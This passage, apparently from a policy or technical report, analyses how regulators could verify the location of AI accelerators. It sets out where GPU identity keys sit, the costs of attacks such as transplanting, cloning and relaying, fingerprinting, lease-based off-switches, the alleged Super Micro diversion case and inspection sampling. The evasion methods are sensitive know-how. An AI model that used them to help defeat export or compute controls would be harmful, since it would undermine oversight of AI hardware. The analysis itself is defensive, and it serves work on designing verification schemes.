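Parno traced the weakness to the assumption that if a computer reports that a particular TPM is installed in it, the report is true. He wrote the user's reasoning as a set of logical rules that included this assumption, and showed that a false report from malware led to the contradiction that the computer was both trusted and untrusted. He concluded that the user should accept such a report only through a secure connection to the TPM itself, or from a trusted person who knows which TPM is inside.

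For accelerators, the manufacturer's record of which identity belongs to which die could take the place of that trusted person. But Parno assumed that the computer was physically secure, whereas the owner of a tracked accelerator can rearrange the equipment after the manufacturer has made its record. The record also does not show which chip is doing a particular job. To establish that, the verifier or customer must encrypt the lease or the data so that only the die that signed the reply can decrypt it. The owner could still forward the encrypted material to Shenzhen, but the accelerators there could not use it unless the firmware in Johor released the decrypted version.

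Identifying chips more reliably would not be enough to detect a proxy reply. The fingerprint that Tee and Happel propose would correctly identify the GPU in Johor, because that GPU is genuine and is where the registry says it should be.

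## Where the identity key sits and which attacks that permits

Relaying works wherever the accelerator stores its identity key, but transplanting and cloning both depend heavily on where the designer put it.

The identity key can sit in five main places. From closest to the compute to farthest, they are the compute die, another die in the same package, a security chip on the accelerator's board, a part of the server such as its TPM, and software that the operator runs. For each, a verifier needs to know whether the component holding the key can be separated from the compute, how hard it is to extract the key, and which of the owner's equipment the replies pass through.

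The effort an attack requires falls into three rough classes. Software access means reading a file or exploiting a flaw in a program or firmware. Board work means using soldering and measuring equipment to reach the chips and wires on a circuit board. Silicon work means opening a chip's package and probing the circuits inside, usually in a laboratory.

### On the compute die

Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs keep their identity key on the die. In a post about Blackwell, Nvidia states that the factory fuses a private signing key into each GPU and that software, firmware and the host can never access it. A small security processor on the die, the FSP, starts as soon as the GPU has power. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP runs from memory that nobody can change and checks the signature on the next piece of firmware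 before that firmware runs.

It is less clear which processor on the H100's die signs the GPU's attestation. Nvidia publishes few detailed specifications, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together the chip's design from patents, presentations, driver code and experiments. Among their sources, Nvidia's patents assign the signing to SEC2 and give it sole access to the identity key, while a presentation assigns it to the FSP. A reply in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* names a third processor, the GSP, which manages the GPU's resources.

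All three processors are on the same die, so the disagreement doesn't affect transplanting. It could matter for cloning, because the processors are exposed to different software. SEC2 takes requests from ordinary applications and the operating system's driver, whereas the GSP communicates only with the driver.

There may also be two keys to protect. Gu and colleagues write that the GPU signs its report with an attestation key that it derives from identities built into the silicon. Nvidia's assurance in the Blackwell post concerns the fused key. Someone who obtained only the derived key could sign reports as that GPU as long as the verifier accepted its certificate.

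Reading either key would require a firmware flaw or physical work on the silicon. Nvidia's threat model excludes opening the GPU's package and probing the connections inside, which Gu and colleagues describe as "highly impractical in real-world scenarios". The GPU therefore doesn't encrypt its own memory while it runs. The threat model also excludes removing the GPU from the server, which it treats as a denial-of-service attack because it only deprives the customer of a machine. In chip tracking, however, the verifier is trying to detect that removal.

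A reply leaves the die through the host's driver and then crosses the owner's network. In confidential mode, the GPU and the driver encrypt their messages, and the driver runs in a protected virtual machine that the cloud operator can't read. But the owner of a smuggled GPU is both operator and customer, so they control the virtual machine and can forward whatever reaches it.

Caliptra is an open design for a security processor in the same position. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware. A chip designer can build it into a die, where it checks firmware and derives the device's identity from a secret in the fuses. Outsiders can inspect its logic, unlike the FSP's, but they still have to trust that the factory built what the designers published. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp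 and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a scanned chip layout against its design code as an open research problem.

Using Caliptra doesn't determine where the key is, so a verifier has to ask for the key's location as well as the design's name. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to use Caliptra, or another open design called OpenTitan, in a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. An owner who got through the enclosure could transplant that processor like any other separate part.

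### On another die in the same package

Large accelerators often combine several dies in one package. According to *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, a set of online lecture notes, Nvidia's B200 has two compute dies that work as a single GPU, joined by a link that carries 10 terabytes a second. A designer could put the identity key on one of the compute dies or on a smaller die that handles communication with the rest of the server.

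Removing the key holder from such a package means detaching a die that the factory joined to a shared base through very fine connections. An attacker would then have to mount it on something that supplied power and a path for messages. Either part could fail in the process. Reading the key takes the same effort as on a single compute die, and the replies leave through the same driver and network. 5G CATS, which puts a radio inside the accelerator's package, avoids the driver for its timed replies but still relies on the package staying closed.

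In a package with several dies, one die can sign for all of them. Suppose the key is on die A and die B stops working. If the firmware still lets die A start, the verifier receives the same signature as it would if both dies worked. An owner who managed to separate the dies would have one with a valid identity and one with none, although the second would be worth smuggling only if it could run alone.

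Neither Nertney and Mandakolathur nor the Linux kernel documentation specifies which of Blackwell's two dies holds the fused key, whether both have one, or whether one tests the other before signing. Such a test would be fairly easy to secure, because the owner can't tap or lengthen the link between the dies without opening the package. A manufacturer that wants a chip's identity to stand for the whole accelerator should publish what the signing die checks. Until then, a registry entry for a B200 shows that at least one die, with its key, is present and working.

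### In a security chip on the accelerator's board

Some accelerator boards carry a separate security chip, which Nvidia calls an external root of trust. The one on the H100's SXM5 module is a CEC1736, according to the name of an update file in Dell's support article *PowerEdge*. Its maker, Microchip, sells it as a configurable chip that protects a system's firmware and can attest that important devices are authentic. Blackwell systems also have such chips, which Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* lists among the GPU tray parts that an update covers.

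On the H100, this chip does not hold the GPU's identity. According to the reply on Nvidia's forum, it controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware, starts before the FSP and checks the FSP's firmware, which the FSP then checks again. It can also sign a report on itself and the flash contents and send it by a route that bypasses the GPU. Only some boards have the chip, so the H100 die can probably start without it, in which case removing it would not disable a diverted accelerator.

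On a board of this kind, the GPU and the external chip can each produce a genuine signature. The external chip's certificate leads back to Nvidia's root certificate, and the GPU also has a certificate from Nvidia. A verifier who checked only that a certificate came from Nvidia could accept the external chip's signature as the GPU's. An owner could then transplant the accepted identity with board work, even though the GPU's own identity can't leave the die. The verifier must also check what kind of device the certificate describes.

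Nvidia does use external chips to hold the identity of other components. In its GB200 racks, the switch chips that connect the GPUs have an external security chip. According to Nvidia, this chip signs measurements of its own internal firmware and of the two flash memories that store the switch's firmware. The signature therefore covers stored files, and Nvidia does not describe any test of the switch silicon. The management system's listing records which component each security chip protects. If an accelerator maker copied this arrangement for a compute die, an owner could pass the check by moving the security chip and its flash memory to a decoy, unless the maker had also paired the chip with the die.

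Reading the key requires a different attack. Microchip's CEC173x chips can derive secrets from manufacturing variation, and the company rates their attack resistance as Enhanced-Basic, the second of four levels on a scale that European evaluators developed for smart cards. This rating implies that cheap, quick attacks should fail, but it doesn't guarantee resistance to a well-funded laboratory. O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware for AI governance may have to withstand attackers as capable as states, which would call for a higher rating.

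Replies from a board chip often travel over the server's management wiring instead of through the GPU's driver, but they must still pass through the owner's management controller or host.

### In the server's TPM or management controller

A TPM identifies a server, and a server can keep running after its accelerators are removed. Nvidia's *Appendix B* specifies a TPM for each four-GPU compute tray in its GB300 racks. If a verifier used the TPM's key to identify the GPUs, the owner could remove all four and leave the tray running as a decoy, without moving the TPM.

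The TPM's signature would probably not change, because it describes how the main processor started. On a GB200 switch tray, for example, Nvidia uses a separate TPM to sign measurements of the start-up firmware, drivers and security settings. Measuring the GPUs as well would add little, because an owner with access to the board can give a TPM false measurements.

The TPM's key is usually better protected than the rest of the server, but the owner has little reason to extract it, because the TPM can still sign with it after the GPUs have been removed.

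The management controller is a small computer on the server's motherboard with its own network connection. Technicians use it to switch the server on and off, update firmware and fix faults when the main operating system is down. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn that access to it "in the wrong hands" could be catastrophic. They write in their white paper that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block the controller's access to customers' data and give it only anonymous information about the card's health. A tracking scheme that relied on the controller to identify individual GPUs could conflict with that restriction.

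In Nvidia's own systems, a security chip attests to the controller's firmware. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists one chip for the controller and another for the server's start-up firmware. Some products return identities from more than one place. The attestation commands for Nvidia's BlueField cards, which handle networking and storage for servers, offer an internal identity for the card's processors and network parts and an external one for its management controller. A valid BlueField signature means little unless the verifier knows which identity produced it.

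More often, the controller carries other parts' replies. In the GB200 switch system, Nvidia has the controller collect signed measurements from the security chips, and an outside verifier deals only with the controller. The controller can't forge those signatures, but three features of the process would weaken a location check:

- The verifier has to log in, and the owner runs the controller and issues the account.
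- One of the interfaces makes the random number optional. If the caller leaves it out, the controller chooses it, so the verifier has no assurance that the signature is fresh.
- The controller doesn't return the signature immediately. It creates a task, and the verifier asks later whether the task has finished.

The delay is harmless for checking firmware but a problem for measuring distance. If the time needed to schedule and complete the task varied by 20 ms, a distance check would have to allow at least 20 ms of slack, enough to hide a relay of 2,000 km. To use this channel for location checks, a maker would need to add a separate, immediate reply to a timed challenge.

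### In software that the operator runs

A key stored in a file or an ordinary program is the easiest to copy. An owner with administrator access can read it, load it onto any server and discard the original machine. Encrypting the file doesn't help if the program has to decrypt it on the owner's computer. Running the program in a protected area of the server's processor makes copying harder, but the attacks on Intel and AMD processors described in the section on cloning show that an owner with the hardware can undermine that protection.

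For Blackwell GPUs, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence checks evidence signed by the GPU. For Hopper GPUs, it relies only on readings from an agent program on the host, which the owner can alter. An H100 in that service is therefore in the weakest position of the five, even though its die has its own key.

When operators are honest, software keys can still reveal a machine that staff moved by mistake or an entry that nobody updated. A verifier shouldn't rely on them to detect an owner who is trying to hide something.

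### The placements compared

The table below lists remote relays and proxy replies separately. "Survives" means that the diverted accelerator still works after the attack.

| Placement | Transplanting | Cloning | Remote relay | Proxy reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die | Not by this route | Possible only if a firmware flaw or silicon work exposes the key and the accelerator survives | Possible only if the detour fits in the timing slack | Possible only if nothing ties the lease or job to the signing die |
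| Another die in the package | Possible only if the key holder and the remaining dies both work after separation | Possible only if a firmware flaw or silicon work exposes the key and the compute dies survive | Possible only if the detour fits in the timing slack | Possible only if nothing ties the lease or job to the compute dies |
| Security chip on the board | Possible only if the chip and the compute die are unpaired or the pairing fails | Possible only if an attack defeats the chip's own protection | Possible only if the detour fits in the timing slack | Possible only if nothing ties the lease or job to the compute die |
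| TPM or management controller | Possible | Possible only if an attack defeats the part's key storage | Possible only if the detour fits in the timing slack | Possible |
| Operator-run software | Not by this route | Possible | Possible only if the detour fits in the timing slack | Possible |

The compute die and operator-run software have the same entry under transplanting, but for opposite reasons. The owner can't move a key on the compute die without moving the compute too. A software key has no physical part to move, but the owner can copy it instead. Counting the attacks each placement rules out would therefore be a poor way to choose between them.

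The remote relay column has the same entry in every row because the key's position determines only what the key is attached to, not where the accelerator is. Placement affects relaying indirectly, through the timing slack, because a reply straight from a circuit on the die varies less in timing than one that waits for a management controller to finish a task.

A security chip on the board must be paired with the AI chip to resist transplanting and shielded to resist cloning. Neither defence protects against the other attack, so a maker can truthfully advertise a highly rated security chip and still sell an accelerator whose identity can be removed by reworking the board.

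### Hardened parts against closeness to the compute

An owner will generally choose the cheapest attack that works. If *T* is the cost of transplanting one accelerator's key holder and *X* is the cost of extracting its key without ruining the accelerator, the design's resistance to these two attacks is

min(*T*, *X*)

The figures in the next table are invented, because nobody has published a price for extracting a GPU's key. They are based on an assumed accelerator value of $30,000.

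| Design | *T* | *X* | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board chip, unpaired | $3,000 | $40,000 | $3,000 |
| Board chip, unpaired, ten times harder to read | $3,000 | $400,000 | $3,000 |
| Board chip, paired with the die | $50,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Key on the compute die | No such attack | $20,000 | $20,000 |

Spending more on the chip's shielding doesn't help while transplanting costs $3,000. Putting the key on the compute die is more secure than using an unpaired chip, even though the key is easiest to read there. The paired chip does best, and it is the only design in which the cheaper attack costs more than the accelerator. If extracting the key from the compute die cost $60,000, that design would rank above the paired chip, so the choice between them depends on an extraction cost that designers don't yet know.

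Relaying limits the value of all four designs. At the lowest price in the IAPS range, a private line from Johor to Shenzhen would cost $1,920 per accelerator per year if 1,000 accelerators shared it. A smuggler with that many accelerators does not need to tamper with the hardware unless the verifier's time limit is too short for a relayed response.

A separate chip is easier to harden than a compute die because its designer controls the whole design. Shields, sensors and storage can take up most of a small chip, and an evaluator can test it in isolation. A key on a compute die shares its silicon with billions of transistors whose designers care mainly about speed, and with processors that run complicated firmware.

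The separate chip also has an advantage if the verifier wants the key to change over time. The fastest chip-making processes generally offer fuses but no rewritable memory that keeps its contents without power. Hopper GPUs keep rewritable settings outside the compute die. Gu and colleagues describe the confidential-computing setting as stored in a memory chip attached to the GPU. If the die renewed its identity key every month, it would have to store the key in similar external memory. The die could encrypt the new key first, but the owner could later restore an old copy of that memory and bring back a retired key. A security chip with its own rewritable storage avoids this.

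If the signing circuit is on the compute die, the owner can't put a longer wire between the two. The design also needs no pairing protocol, which could go wrong, and the manufacturer doesn't have to pair them again at every repair.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the same choice in designs for metering how much an accelerator computes. One design spreads thousands of small blocks across the die, each of which disables part of the chip if there is no licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but no single barrier surrounds them. The alternative is one processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to protect but is a single point of failure. The paper favours the enclosure against more determined opponents. For domestic rules and cooperative cloud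 companies, it suggests starting with the performance counters already in GPUs, which are the cheapest option but the easiest to tamper with.

The comparison doesn't apply directly to identity keys, which are useless once someone has read them. Each small block holds a public key for checking licences and stores no secrets, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it.

A designer can put the identity key in a hardened chip and store only that chip's public key on the compute die. The die can then check that it is paired with the right chip without holding a secret, but it needs a good source of random numbers. For the hardened chip to check the die in return and reject a decoy, the die must hold a secret too.

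The enclosed metering processor could also be tied to the accelerator by having all the accelerator's data pass through it. An owner who moved the processor to a decoy would then cut the accelerator off, unless the owner could rewire the connection to bypass the missing processor. Nobody has yet measured how much routing the data this way would slow the accelerator down. A chip that only signs occasional challenges wouldn't slow it noticeably, but the accelerator would keep working if the owner removed that chip.

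### What firmware can change on accelerators already sold

Firmware can change how the die uses its existing key, but it can't move the key, add a fused secret, give a board tamper sensors or replace the FSP's fixed start-up code. Nvidia could in principle add a faster signing routine for timed challenges, put more information in the signed report or make the GSP require a lease before it allocates the GPU's resources. Nvidia has not documented whether the signing hardware is fast and consistent enough for tight time limits.

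Getting the owner to agree to an update is harder than installing it. The DGX guide estimates about 11 minutes to update the whole GPU tray of an H100 or H200 system, and 34 seconds for each of the two security chips on the motherboard. On Hopper and Blackwell, the start-up checks stop an owner from loading firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, but older versions are signed too. An owner who dislikes a new lease rule can therefore keep the old firmware unless Nvidia has revoked it.

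An identity key on the GPU's die lets the verifier put some pressure on owners to update firmware. The signed report includes measurements of the GPU's firmware, so the verifier can reject any GPU that reports an old version. A rejected GPU can still compute, but its owner can't pass verification without installing the update. A server's TPM doesn't allow this, because its signature covers the server's software and not the accelerator's firmware.

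In a post on confidential computing, Nvidia says the on-die root of trust and attested start-up began with Hopper. The older V100 checks that its firmware is authentic, and the Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old versions and defences against deliberately induced faults. These features protect the GPU from bad firmware, but they aren't a documented way for it to prove its identity to an outsider. For an Ampere GPU such as the A100, a verifier would have to rely on a key elsewhere in the server or on an attached device.

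Baker and colleagues see the same divide in their survey of ways to verify agreements on AI. Features built into the chip could give the clearest view of what it is doing, but states might have to replace insecure chips. Separate monitoring devices can be added to existing hardware, and their designers can concentrate on security, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip. If an attached device holds the identity key, it is as easy to transplant as a separate chip on the board unless a tamper-detecting casing encloses it with the accelerator. Every repair would then break the casing's seal.

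New silicon would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip metering would need 18 months to four years of development, and another four years to become widespread enough. Changing where the key sits would probably take about as long, since it also requires a new die or package. Schemes that start before then have to work with the A100s and H100s that owners already have.

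## Checks that do not rest on the key alone

No firmware update can change where the identity key is stored in A100s and H100s already sold, so a verifier who doubts the key needs another kind of check. The verifier can test whether the registered compute die is the one responding, make the accelerator's work depend on a lease, or inspect the hardware in person.

### Recognising a GPU by its own circuits

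Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its manufacturing differences instead of a key, and they measure those differences with a test program. The H200, a later version of the H100, calculates in many separate units that run in parallel. The program makes one thread (a single stream of instructions) in each unit race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The number a thread reads shows its place in the race, and the order varies from GPU to GPU. The program repeats the race many times. A seed from the verifier determines which thread runs in each unit and how long it waits before starting. The full list of numbers is the fingerprint.

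Before the GPU goes on sale, the verifier runs the program several times for each of many seeds and stores the resulting lists of numbers. Later it sends the GPU one of those seeds and compares the reply with the stored lists by adding up the differences between corresponding numbers. For example, the lists (3, 7, 12) and (4, 7, 10) are 3 apart. Lists from the same GPU should be much closer together than lists from different GPUs.

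Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200s rented from a cloud service. They ran each of two seeds ten times on every GPU, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and the other two as later checks, then combined the results over the possible ways of splitting the runs. The closest stored fingerprint belonged to the right GPU 98.8% of the time with a single run (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%) and 100% of the time when they kept the better match of two runs (98.5% to 100%). Guessing would have been right about 4% of the time.

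A verifier would face a harder task than picking the closest of 24 records, because the GPU that replied might not be in the registry. The verifier therefore needs a cut-off distance beyond which it rejects a reply. Tee and Happel found that a single GPU can occasionally produce quite different fingerprints, so a strict cut-off would reject honest owners and a loose one might accept other GPUs. They don't report error rates for any particular cut-off. Even a 1.2% error rate would mean 1,200 false alarms a day in a fleet of 100,000 GPUs checked daily, though running the test twice should remove most of them.

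The fingerprint must also stay the same for years. Tee and Happel say it still needs to be tested after shipping and power cuts, at different temperatures, and on many more GPUs and seeds. These tests are basic requirements, because a tracked GPU would be registered at the factory and then shipped to a warm data centre on another continent.

Registration takes time too. If the verifier checks each GPU daily for five years, never reuses a seed and stores eight runs per seed, the factory has to run the program 14,608 times on every GPU, which takes almost 12 hours. Weekly checks would cut this to under two hours. For GPUs already in use, the verifier would have to register them at the owner's site, and an owner could present the wrong GPU.

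The verifier would no longer depend on secrets inside the chips, but it would have to keep a large set of stored fingerprints secret. Unlike a public key, the fingerprints are not safe to publish, because anyone with a copy could answer for every GPU on the list, for every seed the verifier has not yet used. A regulator who shared the records with an ally would have to trust the ally to guard them.

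If the records are safe, the fingerprint exposes a simple transplant or clone, because a decoy with the right key still lacks the right die. The owner can then only relay, forwarding the seed to the real GPU and returning its answer, so the verifier depends on timing again.

### Why a slow fingerprint hides distance

The verifier times the whole exchange, which consists of the journey there and back plus the 2.9-second run. Suppose an owner makes the program run 1% faster, by rewriting it or by running the GPU above its normal clock speed. That frees 29 ms. At the speed of light in fibre, a relay can use 29 ms to cover

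200 × 29 / 2 = 2,900 km

which is more than the 2,600 km from Johor to Shenzhen. A 5% gain would free 145 ms and hide 14,500 km, farther than most pairs of cities on Earth. Ordinary variation in the running time has the same effect, because the verifier has to allow for it. To keep the hidden distance under 100 km, the verifier would need to know the fastest possible run to within 1 ms in 2,900, or about 0.03%.

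Tee and Happel don't claim to have solved this problem. They suggest several rounds of testing by people who try to break the scheme, with help from manufacturers who know how the GPU works inside. They also suggest writing many different fingerprint programs, so that an owner who has learned to speed up or simulate one can't be sure which one will run next.

Another option is to split the run. Suppose the verifier divides it into 100 short races of 29 ms each and sends each new seed only after receiving the previous answer. A relay from Johor to Shenzhen then adds 26 ms to every race, or 2.6 seconds in total. A program that runs 1% faster saves only 0.29 ms per race, enough to hide 29 km. If *R* is the total running time, *s* the fraction by which the owner can shorten it, and *n* the number of races, the hidden distance is

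*d* = *v* × *s* × *R* / (2 × *n*)

It is unclear whether such short races would still tell GPUs apart. The program includes a warm-up, and repeating the race helps the fingerprint stand out from the noise.

A proxy reply still passes, because the GPU that answers is the right one in the right place.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* also combines a fingerprint with a distance bound. The method is meant for rented GPUs that offer no way to check a manufacturer's key. This makes it attractive for older GPU models, but it gives weaker guarantees than a cryptographic identity. According to the paper, a host with physical control can still cut the power, refuse to run the test or avoid the services that would request it.

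### Silence and permission to compute

An owner who refuses every test can defeat any scheme that relies only on reports. Suppose the owner in Johor ships 200 accelerators to Shenzhen and disconnects them from the internet. The registry shows that 200 identities have stopped reporting, and the verifier may send inspectors to Johor, but it has no way to limit the loss, and the accelerators keep computing in Shenzhen for years.

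James Petrie points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown place if its owner shields it and keeps it offline. The chip therefore has to be off by default. If the die stops calculating whenever it has no valid lease, an accelerator that stops communicating will soon stop working.

The length of the lease determines how much work a smuggler gets and how long an honest site can keep running through a network failure. If a lease lasts seven days and accelerators renew it daily, an honest site can lose its connection for six days without stopping. The 200 accelerators in Shenzhen could do up to 1,400 accelerator-days of work before stopping. A one-day lease would cut that to 200, but a single day's outage could stop an honest data centre. Failed checks need similar tolerance, so 5G CATS takes away no more than one lease period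 after a missed reply.

Leases make transplanting and cloning harder but do not prevent them, because an operator can still use a transplanted or copied key in Johor to obtain leases for the accelerators in Shenzhen. To prevent this, the verifier has to time a reply from the same die that will use the lease, and the key in that die must be safe from copying. A relay can also obtain the lease if it replies within the time limit.

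### Thousands of locks on one die

A lease also fails if an attacker defeats the circuit that enforces it. Petrie had earlier proposed a firmware lock that uses security hardware already in the chip, because it would be the fastest to deploy, but it would give a determined attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* instead proposes spreading thousands of small authorisation blocks across the die, among the circuits that do the calculations.

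Each block works independently. It generates a random number, and the chip collects these numbers from all the blocks and sends them to an authoriser, usually through the owner. The authoriser signs a licence for each number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the circuit at the factory, then adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Each operation the block permits reduces the allowance by one, and the block permits no more once the allowance reaches zero. Each block controls a small but necessary job, such as adding numbers or directing packets of data left or right, so a chip with blocked parts produces wrong results.

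The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers on, so an owner can't save up licences in Johor and use them in Shenzhen unless the chip stays powered throughout the journey.

The design gets its strength from having many blocks. Suppose an attacker has a 99.9% chance of disabling any one block without damaging the circuits around it. With 10,000 blocks, the chance of disabling them all without damage would be 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. In practice the attempts may not be independent, and an attacker who found a method that always worked would not face these odds. Petrie also notes that the most advanced chips have features too small for the most common circuit-editing tools to resolve.

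The design aims to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips by a well-funded group outside government, with a budget of perhaps $1 billion. Petrie treats a hostile state as a more ambitious target. Several attacks remain:

- **Forwarding.** The licence shows that someone approved this chip's number, but not where the chip is. The numbers may travel by any route, and Petrie even suggests carrying them on storage devices in an emergency.
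- **Stolen signing keys.** Anyone with the authoriser's secret key can issue unlimited licences. The matching public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it on chips already sold. Petrie would use different keys for different batches and require several parties to sign together.
- **A flaw common to every block.** If one design mistake lets an attacker raise the allowance, it works 10,000 times. Petrie would therefore mix several independent designs on each chip.
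- **Unguarded paths.** An attacker could write programs that use only the circuits with no block in the way, so the designer has to check the whole layout for gaps.
- **Sabotage at the factory.** An insider could add a hidden way around the blocks, which auditors would have to look for by taking apart and imaging some of the finished chips.

One alternative design uses no cryptography, in case someone breaks the mathematics of signatures. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence must contain 50 of them, which the block selects at random. An owner who recorded about 100 licences would know at most half of the bits, and would have to guess about 25 of every 50. That would take up to 2²⁵ (about 34 million) attempts, or roughly a year if the block waited a second between them. But the chip stores these bits, so a thief could try to extract them.

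Transplanting and cloning therefore don't defeat the blocks, because there is no separate part to move and, in the main design, no secret to copy. Both attacks could still be used against whatever identity check the authoriser uses to decide who gets a licence. Relaying could still be used against both the blocks and the identity check.

### The dummy servers

The alleged Super Micro scheme diverted servers to China without any attack on keys, locks or timing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, unsealed in March 2026. It names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three had a firm in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024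 and 2025. The firm's shippers then allegedly repacked many of the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

When the company's compliance staff audited the warehouses in August 2025, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas for them to count. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers between boxes and replicas, while surveillance cameras recorded them. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates that inspection to December 2025. It says the indictment also describes a "friendly" auditor, restricted access during audits, and false leases meant to show that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its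 purchases. Avellar and Grunewald report that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

These are allegations, and Super Micro is not a defendant. The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported in October 2026 that Sun had pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle goods and obstruct justice. Liaw had pleaded not guilty and Chang remained a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

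As described, the replicas would have failed any check that asked a chip to sign a fresh challenge. But the boxed servers had no power or network connection, so the inspectors could not challenge them from outside. If an inspector had picked a few boxes at random, plugged in the servers and asked the GPUs to sign, the defendants would have needed a working key for every replica, and thousands of transplanted or extracted keys would cost much more than thousands of empty cases. Inspectors should also choose the boxes themselves from the registry's list of serial numbers, because a site that chooses for them can offer the few genuine machines it still has.

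### Asking for the accelerator itself

Random return requests avoid most of the staging, because the owner sends the hardware to the inspector. In Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, the owner of a randomly chosen accelerator has 24 to 48 hours to send it in. The owner must use an established courier, which makes it harder to ship the accelerator from somewhere else. BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve stock while it tests the original. A missing, late or altered accelerator leads to an investigation. The scheme's intake offices could also receive failed boards. To limit costs, the scheme could start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

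The deadline is the weak part. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a tight deadline helps to confirm that the accelerator was already in the country, but a flight from Shenzhen to the Johor area takes about four hours, so a smuggler with a reliable courier could bring back a single accelerator in a day and hand it over at the approved site. Smuggling it across two borders each time is risky, and the owner has to take it out of a working server in Shenzhen, so the request burdens the smuggler even when it fails to expose the diversion. Asking first for a signed reply within a few minutes would show whether the accelerator was online, but not where it was unless the verifier also timed the reply tightly.

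What staff do with the accelerator on arrival matters as much as the deadline. A careful owner could send something that passes a visual check, so a thorough intake would go through these steps:

1. Compare the serial number with the registry. A copied label passes this step.
2. Install the accelerator in the verifier's own computer, in a room with no outside connection, and ask it to sign a fresh challenge. A dead board with a transplanted key holder could pass, and so could a replica with a copied key.
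3. Make the same accelerator do demanding calculations at full speed, which requires a working compute die of the right model.
4. If the verifier has fingerprints on file, compare one with the result of a new run.

The intake has to verify identity and compute on the same piece of hardware in the same session. If one clerk checked the signature on Monday and another tested performance on Tuesday, a replica might pass because each clerk saw only the part that worked. The second step alone, the signature check, could approve someone who holds the key but has no accelerator. The third step alone, the performance test, would approve any accelerator of the same model, including one borrowed from another customer.

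The closed room also prevents relaying, because nobody can forward a challenge from it. Timing no longer matters there either, so an owner gains nothing by speeding up the fingerprint. The 2.9-second fingerprint is too slow to locate a GPU remotely, but it could still be very useful at the intake desk.

### How many accelerators to check

Physical checks are too expensive to repeat on every accelerator, so the verifier has to choose a sample. If a fraction *p* of the fleet is missing and the verifier checks *n* accelerators at random, the chance of finding at least one missing accelerator is

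1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of the fleet is missing, a single check has a 95% chance of finding an accelerator that is present. The chance that 59 checks all do so is 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing accelerator. If 1% is missing, the verifier needs 299 checks. Dividing 3 by the missing fraction gives roughly the number needed.

The second column of the table assumes that every check on a missing accelerator detects that it is missing. The third assumes that the owner defeats half of those checks, for example by flying accelerators back in time for the check.

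| Share of fleet missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | If the owner fools half of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the Johor example) | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet. A fleet of a million needs the same 59 checks as a fleet of 10,000, and a fleet of 1,000 needs 57. Sampling a large fleet therefore takes little work, but the result applies only to the fleet as a whole. A regulator who wants the same assurance about each of 100 large data centres needs about 5,900 checks.

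By the same arithmetic, if 299 random returns all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the fleet is missing. In the fleet of more than 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia says it now tracks, almost 1,000 could still be missing, worth about $30 million at $30,000 each. Small diversions can therefore go undetected by sampling for a long time. If 0.1% of the fleet is missing, 59 checks have only about a 6% chance of revealing a missing GPU.

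A single missing accelerator is also weak evidence of smuggling, because hardware breaks. At the 0.45% replacement rate from the Illinois fleet, 299 requests would cover, on average, one or two accelerators that had failed in the past year. If the registry retires failed boards properly, the verifier won't ask for them. Otherwise the verifier needs the failure records before it accuses anyone.

Avellar and Grunewald expect random returns to add only a small fraction to the number of accelerators that data centres already swap out. That holds for a coarse check. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators with about 450 replacements a year, 59 return requests would add 13%. But a finer check with 299 requests would add 66%, and owners who had done nothing wrong would have to do the extra work.

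Sampling from a registry cannot find hardware that never appeared in it. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of declared nuclear sites in Iraq missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the agency later began to combine inspections with a wider range of information about each state. For accelerators, the closest equivalents to that information are sales records, shipping documents and a comparison of a company's purchases with its site's capacity. An inspector who knows only that a site should have thousands of accelerators can notice that the building is too small for them.

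### Cost, access and objections

Avellar and Grunewald rate each method by how effective it is and how much access it requires. The last column of the table gives a way to fool each method.

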